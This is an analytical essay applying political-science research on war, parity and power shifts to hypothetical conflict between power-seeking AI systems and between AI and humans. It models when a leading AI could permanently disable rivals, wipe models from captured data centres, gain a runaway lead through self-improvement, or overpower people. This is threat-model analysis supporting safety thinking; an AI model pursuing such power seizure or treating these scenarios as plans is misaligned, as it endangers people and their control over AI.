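Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that people and AI would be fairly likely to go to war if AI systems had roughly human-level power and goals that conflicted with ours. The two sides could easily disagree about who would win, because they would have no earlier wars to learn from and some weapons that work against bodies would be useless against software. Some people might also assume that AI will always be docile, and so be almost certain they would win. AI would also keep improving, perhaps in sudden jumps. Goldstein cites the political scientist Jack Levy's list of abrupt shifts that made war more likely, which includes Russia's completion of the Trans-Siberian railway in 1904 and Iraq's nuclear programme. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to prevent such a shift.

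To reduce the danger, Goldstein suggests limiting the growth of AI capabilities, measuring the abilities that matter in a conflict, and running war games. More trade between people and AI would also help, because both would then lose more by fighting.

Most of the argument about shifting power also applies to conflict between AI systems. People improve slowly, so nearly all AI progress shifts power away from them, but power shifts between two AI systems only when one grows faster than the other. A limit on growth would therefore help keep the peace between AI systems mainly by slowing the fastest-growing ones.

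The argument about information applies less well to AI systems. Two AI systems trained in similar ways might analyse the same evidence in the same way, and so agree about their chances of winning a conflict more often than people and AI would. They would still have reasons to bluff and to conceal their best methods of attack. Human overconfidence would matter only where people made the decisions.

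This view may matter a lot for states that control AI systems. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of war before any one state develops superintelligence. *Demonstrating Restraint* is more hopeful about cases in which rivals are unsure what the leading state will do, and the model supports this. Suppose fighting destroys a fifth of the resources. A rival that is certain the odds will move 40 points against it will attack. If it instead sees an even chance that the odds won't move at all, the expected shift is 20 points, and it does better to wait. A promise of restraint could therefore prevent a war even if the rival saw only an even chance that it would be kept.

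States and companies also contain people with different interests. Powell shows that leaders may choose a war that is bad for their country if winning would help them stay in power. The managers of an AI company might likewise reject a settlement that was good for the company because they expected to lose their jobs. An AI system with a single set of goals would not have this problem, but it might have an unusual attitude to risk. Fearon argues that a bargain always exists, but he assumes that neither side likes gambling for its own sake. A system that cared only about complete control would see little value in a guaranteed 60 per cent share, and might prefer to fight for a small chance of getting everything.

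## What the record of wars between states shows about equality and inequality

Power transition theorists expect equal rivals to fight more than unequal ones, and balance-of-power theorists expect them to fight less. Political scientists have checked both predictions against about two centuries of records, but *Power, Parity, and Place* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2025) notes that there is still no consensus on whether states are more likely to threaten or use force when they are equally powerful or when one is much stronger. Among great powers already in a dispute, equal power seems to make war more likely. Across all states the link is weaker, and it may not be causal.

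### How researchers count wars and measure power

Most of the tests use data from the Correlates of War project, which lists wars fought since 1816. The project counts a conflict between states as a war if it causes at least 1,000 battle deaths. Wars are rare, so researchers often use the project's longer list of militarized disputes instead. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025) quotes a definition of a dispute as a set of incidents in which governments deliberately and openly threaten, display or use force against each other. Moving warships towards a rival's coast can count, even if nobody fires a shot.

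The usual unit of study is a pair of states in a given year, called a dyad-year. France and Germany in 1913 are one observation, and in 1914 they are another. A world of 190 states has 17,955 pairs every year, and most of them have nothing to fight about. *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (Fogg 2009) gives the example of Nicaragua and Madagascar. Many researchers therefore keep only the pairs in which the states are near each other or at least one is a major power.

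Most studies measure strength with the project's Composite Index of National Capability, which averages a state's share of the world total on six indicators. Two very different states can get the same score, as in this invented example.

| Share of the world total (per cent) | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20 | 4 |
| Urban population | 10 | 8 |
| Military personnel | 15 | 6 |
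| Military spending | 5 | 12 |
| Energy consumption | 5 | 16 |
| Iron and steel production | 5 | 14 |
| **Index (average)** | **10** | **10** |

A researcher would record A and B as perfectly equal even if A were a poor country with a huge army of riflemen and B an industrial one with modern aircraft, though few generals would expect an even fight.

The index leaves out the quality of weapons and training, alliances, geography and nuclear arms. The online tutorial *The Balance of Power and War* points out that it also omits national morale and the quality of diplomacy, which the realist scholar Hans Morgenthau counted as components of power. Some of the figures it does include are shaky. Only 44 per cent of the iron and steel figures come directly from an identifiable source, compared with 87 per cent of those for total population. As the Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes, power has so many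 dimensions that any attempt to quantify it runs into difficulties.

One known bias of the index is that it counts a state's resources without subtracting what the state needs to run itself. Michael Beckley's *The Power of Nations* (2018), summarised in National Affairs' *World order*, argues that such measures exaggerate the strength of poor, populous countries, which spend so much on policing, protecting and serving their own people. Beckley's net measure predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than such measures do. The same correction would matter for AI systems. If one system has 100 units of computing power but needs 70 to serve its customers, and another has 60 but needs 10, the second has more to spare for a conflict (50 units against 30).

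*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel 2019) tested how well the capability ratio, the standard measure comparing two sides' index scores, predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes. The ratio was barely better than random guessing. Machine learning applied to the same underlying data got a score about ten times as good. So the six indicators in the index do contain useful information about who would win, but a simple average loses most of it.

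This is a problem for every test of parity that relies on the index. If many of the pairs labeled equal are really lopsided, and the errors are random, a real effect of parity will look smaller than it is. If the errors are systematic, as Beckley thinks, they could produce an effect that doesn't exist. *The Balance of Power and War* treats this as a smaller problem, since the common measures of power correlate strongly and switching between them seldom makes much difference. But when Carroll and Kenkel replaced the capability ratio with their own score in 18 earlier studies, the models usually fitted better, and in another replication they reached a different conclusion from the original study.

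Researchers could build a better score for states because they had data on two centuries of disputes. No comparable record of conflicts between AI systems exists, so no one can check whether a measure of AI capability predicts who would win.

### Whether equal rivals fight more

Organski and Kugler ran the first well-known test in *The War Ledger*, on the strongest states from about 1860 onwards. War broke out in five of the ten cases in which one contender was overtaking another. It broke out in none of the ten cases without overtaking, even though the contenders were about equal in six of them. Equality was therefore dangerous only when the ranking was changing, which fits the commitment-problem view about as well as it fits power transition theory.

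With only ten overtakings, the true risk of war in an overtaking could plausibly be anything from about 19 to 81 per cent, even if the ten were a random sample. The cases are also not independent, because a world war counts once for each pair of contenders that fought in it.

In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) studied the outbreak of war between all pairs of states from 1816 to 1965. Considered alone, rough equality in power was associated with war. When Bremer considered several factors together and ranked them by importance, sharing a border came first, followed by the lack of an alliance, the lack of an advanced economy and the lack of democracy. The absence of an overwhelming preponderance of power came fifth out of six, ahead only of the presence of a major power. Bremer concluded that scholars might have their priorities badly wrong. The result for power suggests that very lopsided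 pairs are safer than the rest. It does not imply that a pair with power of 100 and 95 is more dangerous than a pair with 100 and 60.

Lemke and Werner (1996) extended Organski and Kugler's test to weaker states by looking for local hierarchies in South America, groups of states that could reach each other with an army. They assumed that a state's strength declines with distance, and adjusted for how many miles a day troops could cover on the local terrain, using travel speeds taken partly from missionaries' records. According to Fogg, power transitions explained a significant share of the wars between these middle-sized states, as well as those between great powers.

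In *Power Parity, Preponderance, and War between Great Powers, 1816-1989*, Moul (2003) criticized much of this literature for reducing conflicts to pairs of states, for overlooking geography, alliances and governments too weak to use their resources, and for mixing ordinary balances of power with nuclear standoffs. After correcting for these problems, Moul found very strong evidence that approximate parity encouraged war between great powers that were in a dispute.

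Moul's result covers only great powers already in a dispute, so it is about which quarrels became wars. Parity might have no effect on whether states quarrel, but it could still make a quarrel more dangerous, because neither side is clearly the one that should back down. If this also holds for AI systems, near-equal ones would have the most to gain from a procedure for settling disputes early.

Most wars are fought between unequal states and coalitions, as Marc Hutchison pointed out to the political scientist Douglas Gibler. Parity could still be dangerous, because most pairs of states are unequal. Suppose 9 out of 90 unequal pairs go to war, and 3 out of 10 equal pairs do. Three-quarters of the wars are then between unequal states, although an equal pair is three times as likely to fight.

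How researchers set up the data can also change the answer. The tutorial *The Balance of Power and War* tests both theories on a single dataset covering 1816 to 2014. When the analysis looks at which state in a pair starts a confrontation, the stronger one is more likely to, which seems to support balance-of-power theory. When it looks only at whether a pair has a confrontation, unequal pairs have fewer, which seems to support power transition theory. The tutorial acknowledges that it cannot explain the difference.

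Both results could be true, because the stronger state could start most of the confrontations in an unequal pair even if unequal pairs have fewer confrontations overall. Suppose each state in an equal pair has a 1 per cent chance of starting a confrontation in a given year, or about 2 per cent for the pair. In an unequal pair, the stronger state might have a 1.2 per cent chance and the weaker one 0.4 per cent, or about 1.6 per cent for the pair. For a group of AI systems, this would mean watching the most capable one most closely, even if a wide gap in capability is safer overall.

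The effects are small in either case. The tutorial's estimates imply that a state ten times as strong as its rival has about 21 per cent higher odds of starting a confrontation than a state equal to its rival. A shared border multiplies the odds by about 23, and a major power in the pair multiplies them by about three. So if AI systems are at all like states, how often they interfere with each other may matter far more than which is stronger.

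### Size, origins and distance

A ratio of capabilities does not show how large the two sides are. In *Gravitating toward War*, Hegre (2008) uses a model based loosely on gravity, in which the risk of conflict between two countries rises with their size and falls with the distance between them. Large states have more interests that can clash and more means to fight over them. Hegre argues that this relationship is stronger than any other found in studies of pairs of states, and that most studies do not account for it properly.

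Unequal pairs are still less prone to conflict in Hegre's data. But when one country alone becomes more powerful, the risk goes up, because its greater size raises the risk more than the greater imbalance lowers it. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is proportional to the product of two AI systems' capabilities, and that a two-to-one imbalance reduces it by 30 per cent. Two systems with 10 units each have a risk score of 100. If one doubles to 20, the score rises to 140 (20 × 10 × 0.7). If one shrinks to 5 instead, the score falls to 35. The ratio is two to one in both cases, but the risk is four times as high in the first. Anyone who wanted to keep the peace through inequality would therefore need to consider how the gap came about, because helping the leader to grow could make conflict more likely.

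Parity might not cause conflict at all. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, points out that new states tend to appear in the same region at about the same time and then develop in similar ways. A collapsing empire, for example, may leave several neighbours with similar resources and unsettled borders. If they fight over the borders, the data will show wars between equals, even though they would have fought just as much if one had been twice as strong as another.

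Gibler used several proxies for the conditions in which states entered the international system, and controlling for any one of them removed the statistical relationship between parity and the start of militarized disputes from 1816 to 2001. Gibler also found no relationship between parity and the wars of that period. Moul could still be right about great powers, which are a small part of Gibler's sample, but the broad claim that equally powerful states fight more looks doubtful.

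This does not settle the matter either, because Gibler found that capability differences between states hardly change over time. If a pair that starts out equal nearly always stays equal, the effect of its equality is hard to separate from the effect of its origins. Because so little changes, tests of parity also mostly compare one pair with another. They therefore provide little evidence about what happens when two unequal rivals become equal, which is what we would want to know about AI systems.

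AI systems could easily produce the same pattern as Gibler's young states. Companies that train similar models on similar chips and release them in the same year will have systems that are close in capability and compete for the same customers and electricity. If those systems came into conflict, an observer might blame their equality when the cause was the competition.

*Power, Parity, and Place* attributes part of the confusion to the loss-of-strength gradient, the decline in a state's power as it operates further from home. A state with a capability of 100 that loses half of it on the way to a rival with 50 arrives as that rival's equal, but a dataset that ignores distance would record the pair as two to one.

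Researchers have to decide how to model the way power declines with distance, and their choice can remove real wars from the sample. Lemke put China and India in separate regional hierarchies because of the Himalayas, but they fought across those mountains in 1962, when by one account they were near parity. Fogg therefore prefers a sliding scale of how much two states matter to each other, which combines their power with the distance between them.

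Access to the target would matter more than physical distance to an AI system that attacked over a network. A system on an isolated network may be harder to reach from the next room than a connected one is from another continent. Two systems with unequal computing power could therefore be nearly equal in any conflict they could actually have, and a change in which machines each can reach could suddenly shift the odds.

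### Whether fast shifts lead to war

Fewer studies have tested the speed of power shifts than have tested parity. In a master's thesis covering nearly all pairs of states between 1821 and 2001, with more than 571,000 observations, Fogg found that war was more likely to start when two states' relative index scores changed faster. This supports the commitment-problem view over the idea that a slow transition is riskier because it lasts longer.

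Fogg also found that the dissatisfied state usually does not start a power transition war. This counts against Organski and Kugler and fits the theory that leading states strike early. But it is hard to say who really started a war. Lemke concedes that the rising state may not be the first to attack, but argues that it usually provokes the war.

*Commitment Problems*, a worked example in an online textbook, tests whether disputes begin in the year before a shift. It measures the shift as the proportional change in the ratio of two states' index scores. If one state stays at 10 and its rival goes from 5 to 6, the ratio falls from 2 to 1.67, a shift of about 0.17. Between 1816 and 2010, more disputes began in the year before larger shifts. The relationship was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, but its practical effect was negligible.

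Causation might run backwards here, as in Herrera and colleagues' study, because preparing for a fight raises two of the six indicators in the index. The measure also relies on governments foreseeing how the index will change, but they may be wrong about it or not think about it at all.

Bargaining theory predicts a small average effect, roughly like the one found, because most shifts between states are tiny. The median shift in the data is 0.05 and the average is 0.08. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of the pair's combined capability, an average shift between equals changes those chances by about two percentage points. In the bargaining model, rivals whose war would destroy a fifth of the resources can avoid war despite a shift of up to 25 points. An average over thousands of mostly small shifts therefore provides little evidence about the rare large shifts that are supposed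 to cause wars.

AI systems could produce much larger shifts than these. In the earlier example of a challenger growing by 12 per cent a month and a leader growing by 5, the ratio between them more than doubles in a year. That is a shift of about 0.54, nearly seven times the average between states. If the two started equal, the faster system's chance of winning would rise from 50 to 68 per cent. Even the slower challenger, growing by 6 per cent a month, would produce a shift of about 0.11 in a year. Shifts as large as 0.54 have been too rare between states for the record to show their effects.

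Carroll and Kenkel provide some of the best evidence for the bargaining view, although it concerns the mismatch between power and benefits rather than speed. They repeated a 2008 study by William Reed and colleagues using their own, better measure of power. Contrary to the original conclusion, they found that conflict was always most likely when the state with fewer benefits was much stronger than the other. Herrera and colleagues found a similar pattern among neighbouring countries, using different data.

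### Whether the weaker powers survive

A list of wars does not show which states gave in without fighting. Suppose a strong state makes demands on 100 weak ones, and 95 submit while 5 fight. Suppose also that among 100 pairs of equal states, 10 fight and the rest compromise. The unequal pairs fight half as often, but 95 weak states have lost something they wanted to keep. Power sharing requires the weaker parties to keep some control, so evidence that unequal pairs seldom fight cannot by itself show that unequal power sharing lasts.

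*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) used eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years to test whether systems of states tend towards balance. It found no general tendency to do so. A related book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), explains that nearly everything scholars believe about balancing comes from modern Europe and the twentieth-century world. Its cases include Assyria, the Greek city-states, Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after Columbus, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900, and they show one state repeatedly coming to dominate the rest.

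Kaufman and colleagues attribute this partly to buck-passing and bandwagoning, but also to other causes. States may misjudge who the real threat is, and a coalition that brings down one dominant state can allow another to take its place. A state may also ally with the would-be hegemon against a local enemy, which can seem sensible to that state but does nothing to balance the system.

The editors chose these eight systems because balance-of-power theory was built to explain Europe, where the great powers did stay roughly balanced, so the systems are not a random sample. The results also depend on the definition of hierarchy. Kaufman and colleagues call a system hierarchic if one state dominates most of it, so they count the Roman world as hierarchic even though Rome never conquered the Parthian Empire. A stricter definition would leave more cases of balance. Still, the cases are enough to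 refute the claim that a balance always returns eventually.

Weaker states sometimes survived domination. In ancient China, Qin conquered its rivals and abolished them, but in early modern East Asia, Ming China mostly left the far weaker Korea and Vietnam to govern themselves in return for tribute and deference. David Kang, who wrote the chapter on this system, attributes its long stability to the distribution of power, trade, and a shared understanding of China's place at the top. Of these, only the distribution of power is a matter of capability. The East Asian system is probably the closest historical example of lasting power sharing under a clear leader, and it depended on China having little wish to take more.

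### From states to AI systems

The main results on great powers rest on a few wars, most of them fought before nuclear weapons existed, so they are limited evidence even where states control the AI systems and would do the fighting themselves. If AI systems act on their own behalf, the record of states can at most show which mechanisms have worked among actors without a ruler. It would still be an open question whether AI systems would have the features that made those mechanisms work.

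The ancient record may be a better guide than the modern one to whether weaker parties survive. Kaufman and colleagues cite Gilpin's point that power and wealth in farming societies came directly from land, so a state that conquered more land became richer and stronger. A modern industrial economy is usually harder to exploit by force. Computing power could work like land for AI systems, with each conquest making the next one easier.

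Kaufman and colleagues note that empires ruling over people with a strong local identity face frequent rebellions, which makes their hegemony harder to establish and keep. An AI system that captures a data centre can wipe the old models from it, leaving nothing there to rebel. Rebellion has broken up many empires, but it might do little to break up an AI system's domain, although people who depended on the displaced systems could still object.

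New entrants could help preserve a balance of power. The historian Ludwig Dehio argued that Europe stayed balanced because powers from its edges, above all Russia and the United States, kept joining the contest against whichever state was about to dominate. New AI developers might do the same, and they could appear much faster than new great powers do. But they would need chips and electricity, and a leading system that controlled the supply of either could keep them out. The ability of newcomers to build capable systems may therefore be a better sign of how long a balance will last than the equality of existing systems.

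The record gives little support for either making AI systems equal to keep the peace or keeping one far ahead, because both effects are too small or too uncertain among states to rely on. The findings about borders are more promising, because states cannot choose their neighbours but people can often choose which AI systems share hardware, networks and tasks. Two systems with separate power supplies and few overlapping jobs would have less to fight over, however unequal their capabilities.

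## Whether the leading AI system could disable the others before they can defend themselves

Few states have been able to remove all their rivals at once, so past wars are little help in judging whether an AI system could. A leading AI system might develop an attack that no other system could yet stop, and use it within days. Its agreements with weaker systems would then last only until it was ready to attack. The danger depends on how far the others lag behind, how long an attack takes, and how quickly the others can build a defence.

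### The lag, attack and defence model

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein combine these three times in a model of two power-seeking AI systems. In the model, an attack permanently disempowers a rival that has no defence, and a finished defence protects its owner permanently. "Takeoff" is the time from a system's creation until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence.

Suppose the rival's takeoff begins *L* days after the leader's, and takeoff lasts *T* days for both. After takeoff, the leader needs *A* days to carry out its attack and the rival needs *D* days to complete its defence. Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes on day *T* + *A* and the defence is ready on day *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader therefore prevails if *T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, which simplifies to *A* < *L* + *D*.

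The length of takeoff doesn't affect whether the leader can attack before its rival can defend itself, because both systems go through it. If takeoff lasts ten years instead of ten days, the leader waits longer to be able to attack, but the rival waits just as much longer to be able to defend itself.

A rival has to catch up with the leader as well as build a defence. If the rival is 4 days behind and a defence takes 3 days to build, it needs 7 days to protect itself. A leader that can attack in 6 days would therefore win, even though defending is twice as fast as attacking.

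Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assume that each one follows a normal distribution with its own average and standard deviation. The table shows their two examples, with times in days and standard deviations in brackets.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that the leader prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | Almost 100 per cent |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | About 0.3 per cent |

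In the second example, the attack comes on average 12 days after the defence is ready (30 − 15 − 3). The combined standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days, so the timing would have to shift in the leader's favour by about 2.8 standard deviations for the attack to come before the defence is ready.

These results are clear-cut partly because the standard deviations are small. If each standard deviation were half its average, the leader's chance would be about 97 per cent in the first example and 24 per cent in the second. Uncertainty that large seems more realistic for a kind of attack nobody has made.

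### What happens when the assumptions change

The simple model leaves out most of the choices the two systems could make. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein extend it to include more of them, working through some extensions in detail and sketching the rest.

| Assumption | What changes without it |
|---|---|
| The leader always attacks and the rival always defends | The leader may hold back if a failed attack would be costly |
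| Only the leader can attack | The rival can also attack, and succeeds against a defending leader if *L* + *A* < *D* |
| Each system knows whether it is ahead | Doubt about its position makes each more likely to defend |
| There are only two systems | The leader has to defeat every rival |
| Both need the same time for takeoff, attack and defence | A slower takeoff adds to the rival's lag |
| The three times settle the outcome | Relative capability affects the odds, so the course of takeoff matters |
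| The systems do not bargain | Gains from trade may give the leader a reason to keep the peace |
| Neither knows what the other has chosen | The rival may start a defence when it learns of an attack plan |
| They meet only once | Later encounters can also decide the outcome |

A leading system that can choose whether to attack will compare the expected value of attacking with the value of peace. Suppose it values total control at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It gains by attacking if its chance of success is above 20 per cent, the point at which attacking is worth as much as peace (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60). If a failed attack would leave it with nothing, it needs a chance above 60 per cent. If failure would be no worse than peace, any chance of success is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the leader to attack in nearly all cases unless failure would bring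 a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, because a system that attacks while it is behind may be too late and will have no defence when the real leader strikes. In the bargaining view, hidden strength makes war more likely, but that view applies to rivals trying to agree on a division, which these systems are not doing.

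The more rivals the leading system has, the more successful attacks it needs. If it has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of five rivals, and the chances are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of disabling all five. It would also have to divide its resources among the five attacks. But the chances would not be independent if all five rivals ran the same flawed software, since one attack might then work on every system.

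The course of takeoff matters if relative capability affects the odds of a successful attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which one project is six months ahead of another. Each needs nine months to reach the point where its AI drives most of its own improvement, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore becomes superintelligent three months before the other project reaches the first point. In the simple model, this gap in capability matters only if it changes the attack, defence or lag times. That seems to be a weakness, because a superintelligent attacker could probably get around a defence that would stop an ordinary one.

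Bargaining may not help the weaker system much, because the leader could accept its concessions and still attack later. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the leader might keep an agreement if it had a lot to gain from trade.

### How far behind the followers are

The best-measured lag today is between closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

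This lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Moonshot had already offered the model through its own service on 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so the company itself was only about 52 days behind. Raschka notes that closed developers may also have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

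Open-weight models lag further behind the leading models in some skills than in others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 in its list of findings, *Open-weight models*, but about seven months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reports a longer lag in cybersecurity than on general tests. The British government's AI Security Institute had earlier found a similar cybersecurity lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

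| Comparison of open-weight and closed models | Lag |
|---|---|
| General index, best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General index, best American open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General index, average for January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Lee and Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |

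If two power-seeking systems were 93 days apart and a defence took 3 days, the trailing system would survive only if the leader's attack took more than 96 days. But an attack in the model has to disable its target permanently, and open-weight models are unusually hard to eliminate because anyone may hold a copy. A leader could take away most of the computing power they run on but would struggle to delete every copy, so the models furthest behind may be some of the hardest to remove.

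The leader's closest rivals are usually other closed models, and they seem to be much less than 93 days behind. Willison reports that in October 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored 53 on one general index, while the best score was 58. Unreleased models may be close too. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that researchers testing such models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If the lag between two systems is close to zero, the leader can disable the other only if attacking is faster than defending.

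### Why a gap in scores is not a gap in power

A lag in test scores measures how long one model takes to match another on the same tasks, but not other parts of capability, such as computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 per cent to China. Even if a Chinese model matched an American one on every test, its owners might be able to run far fewer copies. But American companies and their customers share that 72 per cent, so no single AI system controls all of it.

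Price can reduce the leading system's advantage. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack took about $85 of computing with the closed model Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that got about as far. The same budget would buy nearly twice as many attempts with GLM-5.2. The comparison uses advertised prices, so the real costs may differ.

Tests of attacking skill also leave out the opponent. The simulated networks in AISI's longer tests had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so a model that completed such an attack could still fail against a system that was watching for it. A low score may reflect the developer's choice rather than a lack of skill. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software before releasing the weights. A developer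 that does this could keep a more capable version for itself.

The gap in scores is not proportional to the lag in time. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 31 points behind the leader and Amazon Ergo was 45 points behind, about one and a half times as far, but Ergo's lag in days was nearly twice as long as Kimi's.

### Whether a lead would run away

Some people expect a small lead in AI to grow until nobody can catch up. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*. Its supporters expect AI systems to take over most AI research, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Progress would then depend on the best available AI rather than human experts. The developer with the best AI would improve it fastest, and could also use it to relieve shortages of chips and energy. The developer might then gain a decisive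 advantage by building cyberweapons that disable its rivals' means of retaliation, or defences that stop their nuclear missiles.

The weakest step in this argument is the claim that compounding progress must widen the gap. If two systems double their capability equally often, the leader stays ahead by the same ratio, which is 2^(*L*/*H*) for a lag of *L* months and a doubling time of *H* months. The absolute gap keeps growing, but the odds of winning stay the same if they depend on this ratio.

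| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a 1-month lag | With a 3-month lag | With a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 6 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 1 month | 2 times | 8 times | 128 times |

A lead therefore becomes overwhelming if self-improvement makes the doubling time much shorter than the lag. The three-month lag in the table is close to the 93 days that Raschka measured. A lag of that length would give the leader a modest advantage if capability doubled every year, but an enormous one if it doubled every month.

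How likely the leader is to pull away depends on the returns to self-improvement. If each improvement makes the next one much easier, capability doubles in less and less time and the lead grows. If improvements get harder, the leader's relative advantage shrinks. Suppose capability grows with the square of time, and one system has been improving for 10 months and another for 7. The leader is about twice as capable (100 against 49). Fifty months later, it is only 11 per cent ahead (3,600 against 3,249), although the lag is still three months.

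Current methods give some reason to expect diminishing returns, because developers have to keep multiplying the resources they put into training to reduce a model's errors at a steady rate. A very capable AI might still gain a runaway lead by finding better methods, or by becoming capable enough to disable the others before the returns fell too far.

Training time limits how often a leader can improve itself. If a successor takes three months to train, a leader that is 93 days ahead can train only one before its rival reaches the level the leader started from. Some improvements take less time, though. Maier notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro was built on the same base as its predecessor and differed mainly in later training. Developers can also change a model's tools and instructions in days, without retraining it.

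Hardware also limits how quickly an AI system can grow more capable. Bogaart and colleagues report that the amount of new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, which is fast for an industry that has to build factories and power plants but slow compared with a hypothetical monthly doubling of a system's capability. Even if an AI could design better chips in a week, people or robots would still need months to manufacture and install them.

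Followers can also shorten their lag by copying. They can hire researchers, read published methods, steal secret ones, or train their models on the outputs of a better model, which developers call distillation. American developers strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026. The commentator 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement despite those defences refutes the idea that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. That seems fair, but one release cannot show how much distillation still helps. A leader can also deny followers its best model's outputs by not releasing the model. Followers could still steal the model itself, which could reduce a lag of months to almost nothing.

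So far, the leading AI systems have not steadily extended their lead. Since 2024, open-weight models have mostly stayed two to seven months behind the best models, even as the best models improved enormously. But if progress speeds up, the same lag in months will mean a larger gap in capability. More competitors would probably shorten the lag, since some of them would fall between the leader and the next-best system. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that having more competitors would also make it harder for people to detect dangerous systems or agree not to build them.

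### Whether attacking is easier than defending

In cybersecurity, the attacker tends to have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose the defender's software has 100 flaws and each side finds one at random. The defender has only a 1 per cent chance of having repaired the flaw that the attacker will use. If the defender instead finds and repairs 95, it has a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attacker that knows one flaw, but an attacker that knows ten still has a 42 per cent chance of knowing one that the defender missed. The defender is safe only once it has repaired almost every flaw. Greater investment could therefore eventually favour defence, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out, but the transition to that point might be dangerous.

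AI has made the transition more urgent by speeding up attacks. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) showed that an open-weight model could turn published security fixes into working attacks on a popular web browser before users received the update. Defence time therefore has to include the time needed to deliver a repair to every machine. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 that strained the people who respond to attacks. Lambert takes the strain as a sign that defenders are doing their job, although they may need a long time to catch up.

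The cryptographic weaknesses show that defence can be slow even when the defenders know what to do. Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses are no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer cryptographic standards that the US government recommends. The two companies had planned to take several years to move their own systems to those standards, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. If an attack using such a weakness took a few weeks, a defence that took several months would come too late, however small the lag.

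People can help by starting a defence before the weaker system exists. If they begin *H* days before its takeoff ends, the leader prevails only if *A* < *L* + *D* − *H*. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's first example, the defenders would need a head start of more than 57 days. Automatic tools for finding and repairing flaws could provide that head start, and would also make it harder for an AI system to overpower people. AISI sees the period in which open-weight models lag behind as time for defenders to prepare.

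However, an advantage for attackers may not lead to more wars. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) found only mixed support for the common view that it does. In support of this view, nuclear weapons, which favour defence when each side can survive an attack and retaliate, have coincided with peace among the great powers. Neighbouring states, which can attack each other more easily, have fought more often. But the history of military technology does not support the view. Between 1648 and 1789, European wars were frequent and long, with few decisive battles, which suggests that defence was strong. Between 1815 and 1914, wars were usually short and decisive, which suggests that offence was stronger, but they were rarer.

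Fearon argues that strong offence makes war riskier for the attacker too. When defence was strong, rulers could fight over border provinces without much danger to themselves. After Napoleon, rulers who lost a war were more likely to lose their thrones. AI systems that could delete each other might be cautious for the same reason. But the risk of retaliation would restrain close rivals much more than a leader far ahead, because a rival that is months behind may be unable to strike back.

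Fearon also separates the balance of attack and defence from the balance of power. If only one AI system has a new method that helps it win whether it attacks or defends, that system becomes more powerful, but attacking does not become easier relative to defending. The balance of attack and defence shifts towards attack only if the method helps attackers more than defenders once everyone uses it well. Germany gained an advantage from tanks in the 1930s because it understood them before its rivals did. In the 1970s and 1980s, when both sides in the Cold War had large tank forces in Europe, most experts thought defence had the advantage there. An AI system's advantage from a new method could fade in the same way, provided its rivals survived long enough to adopt it.

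## How AI models behave in experiments with unequal or shifting power

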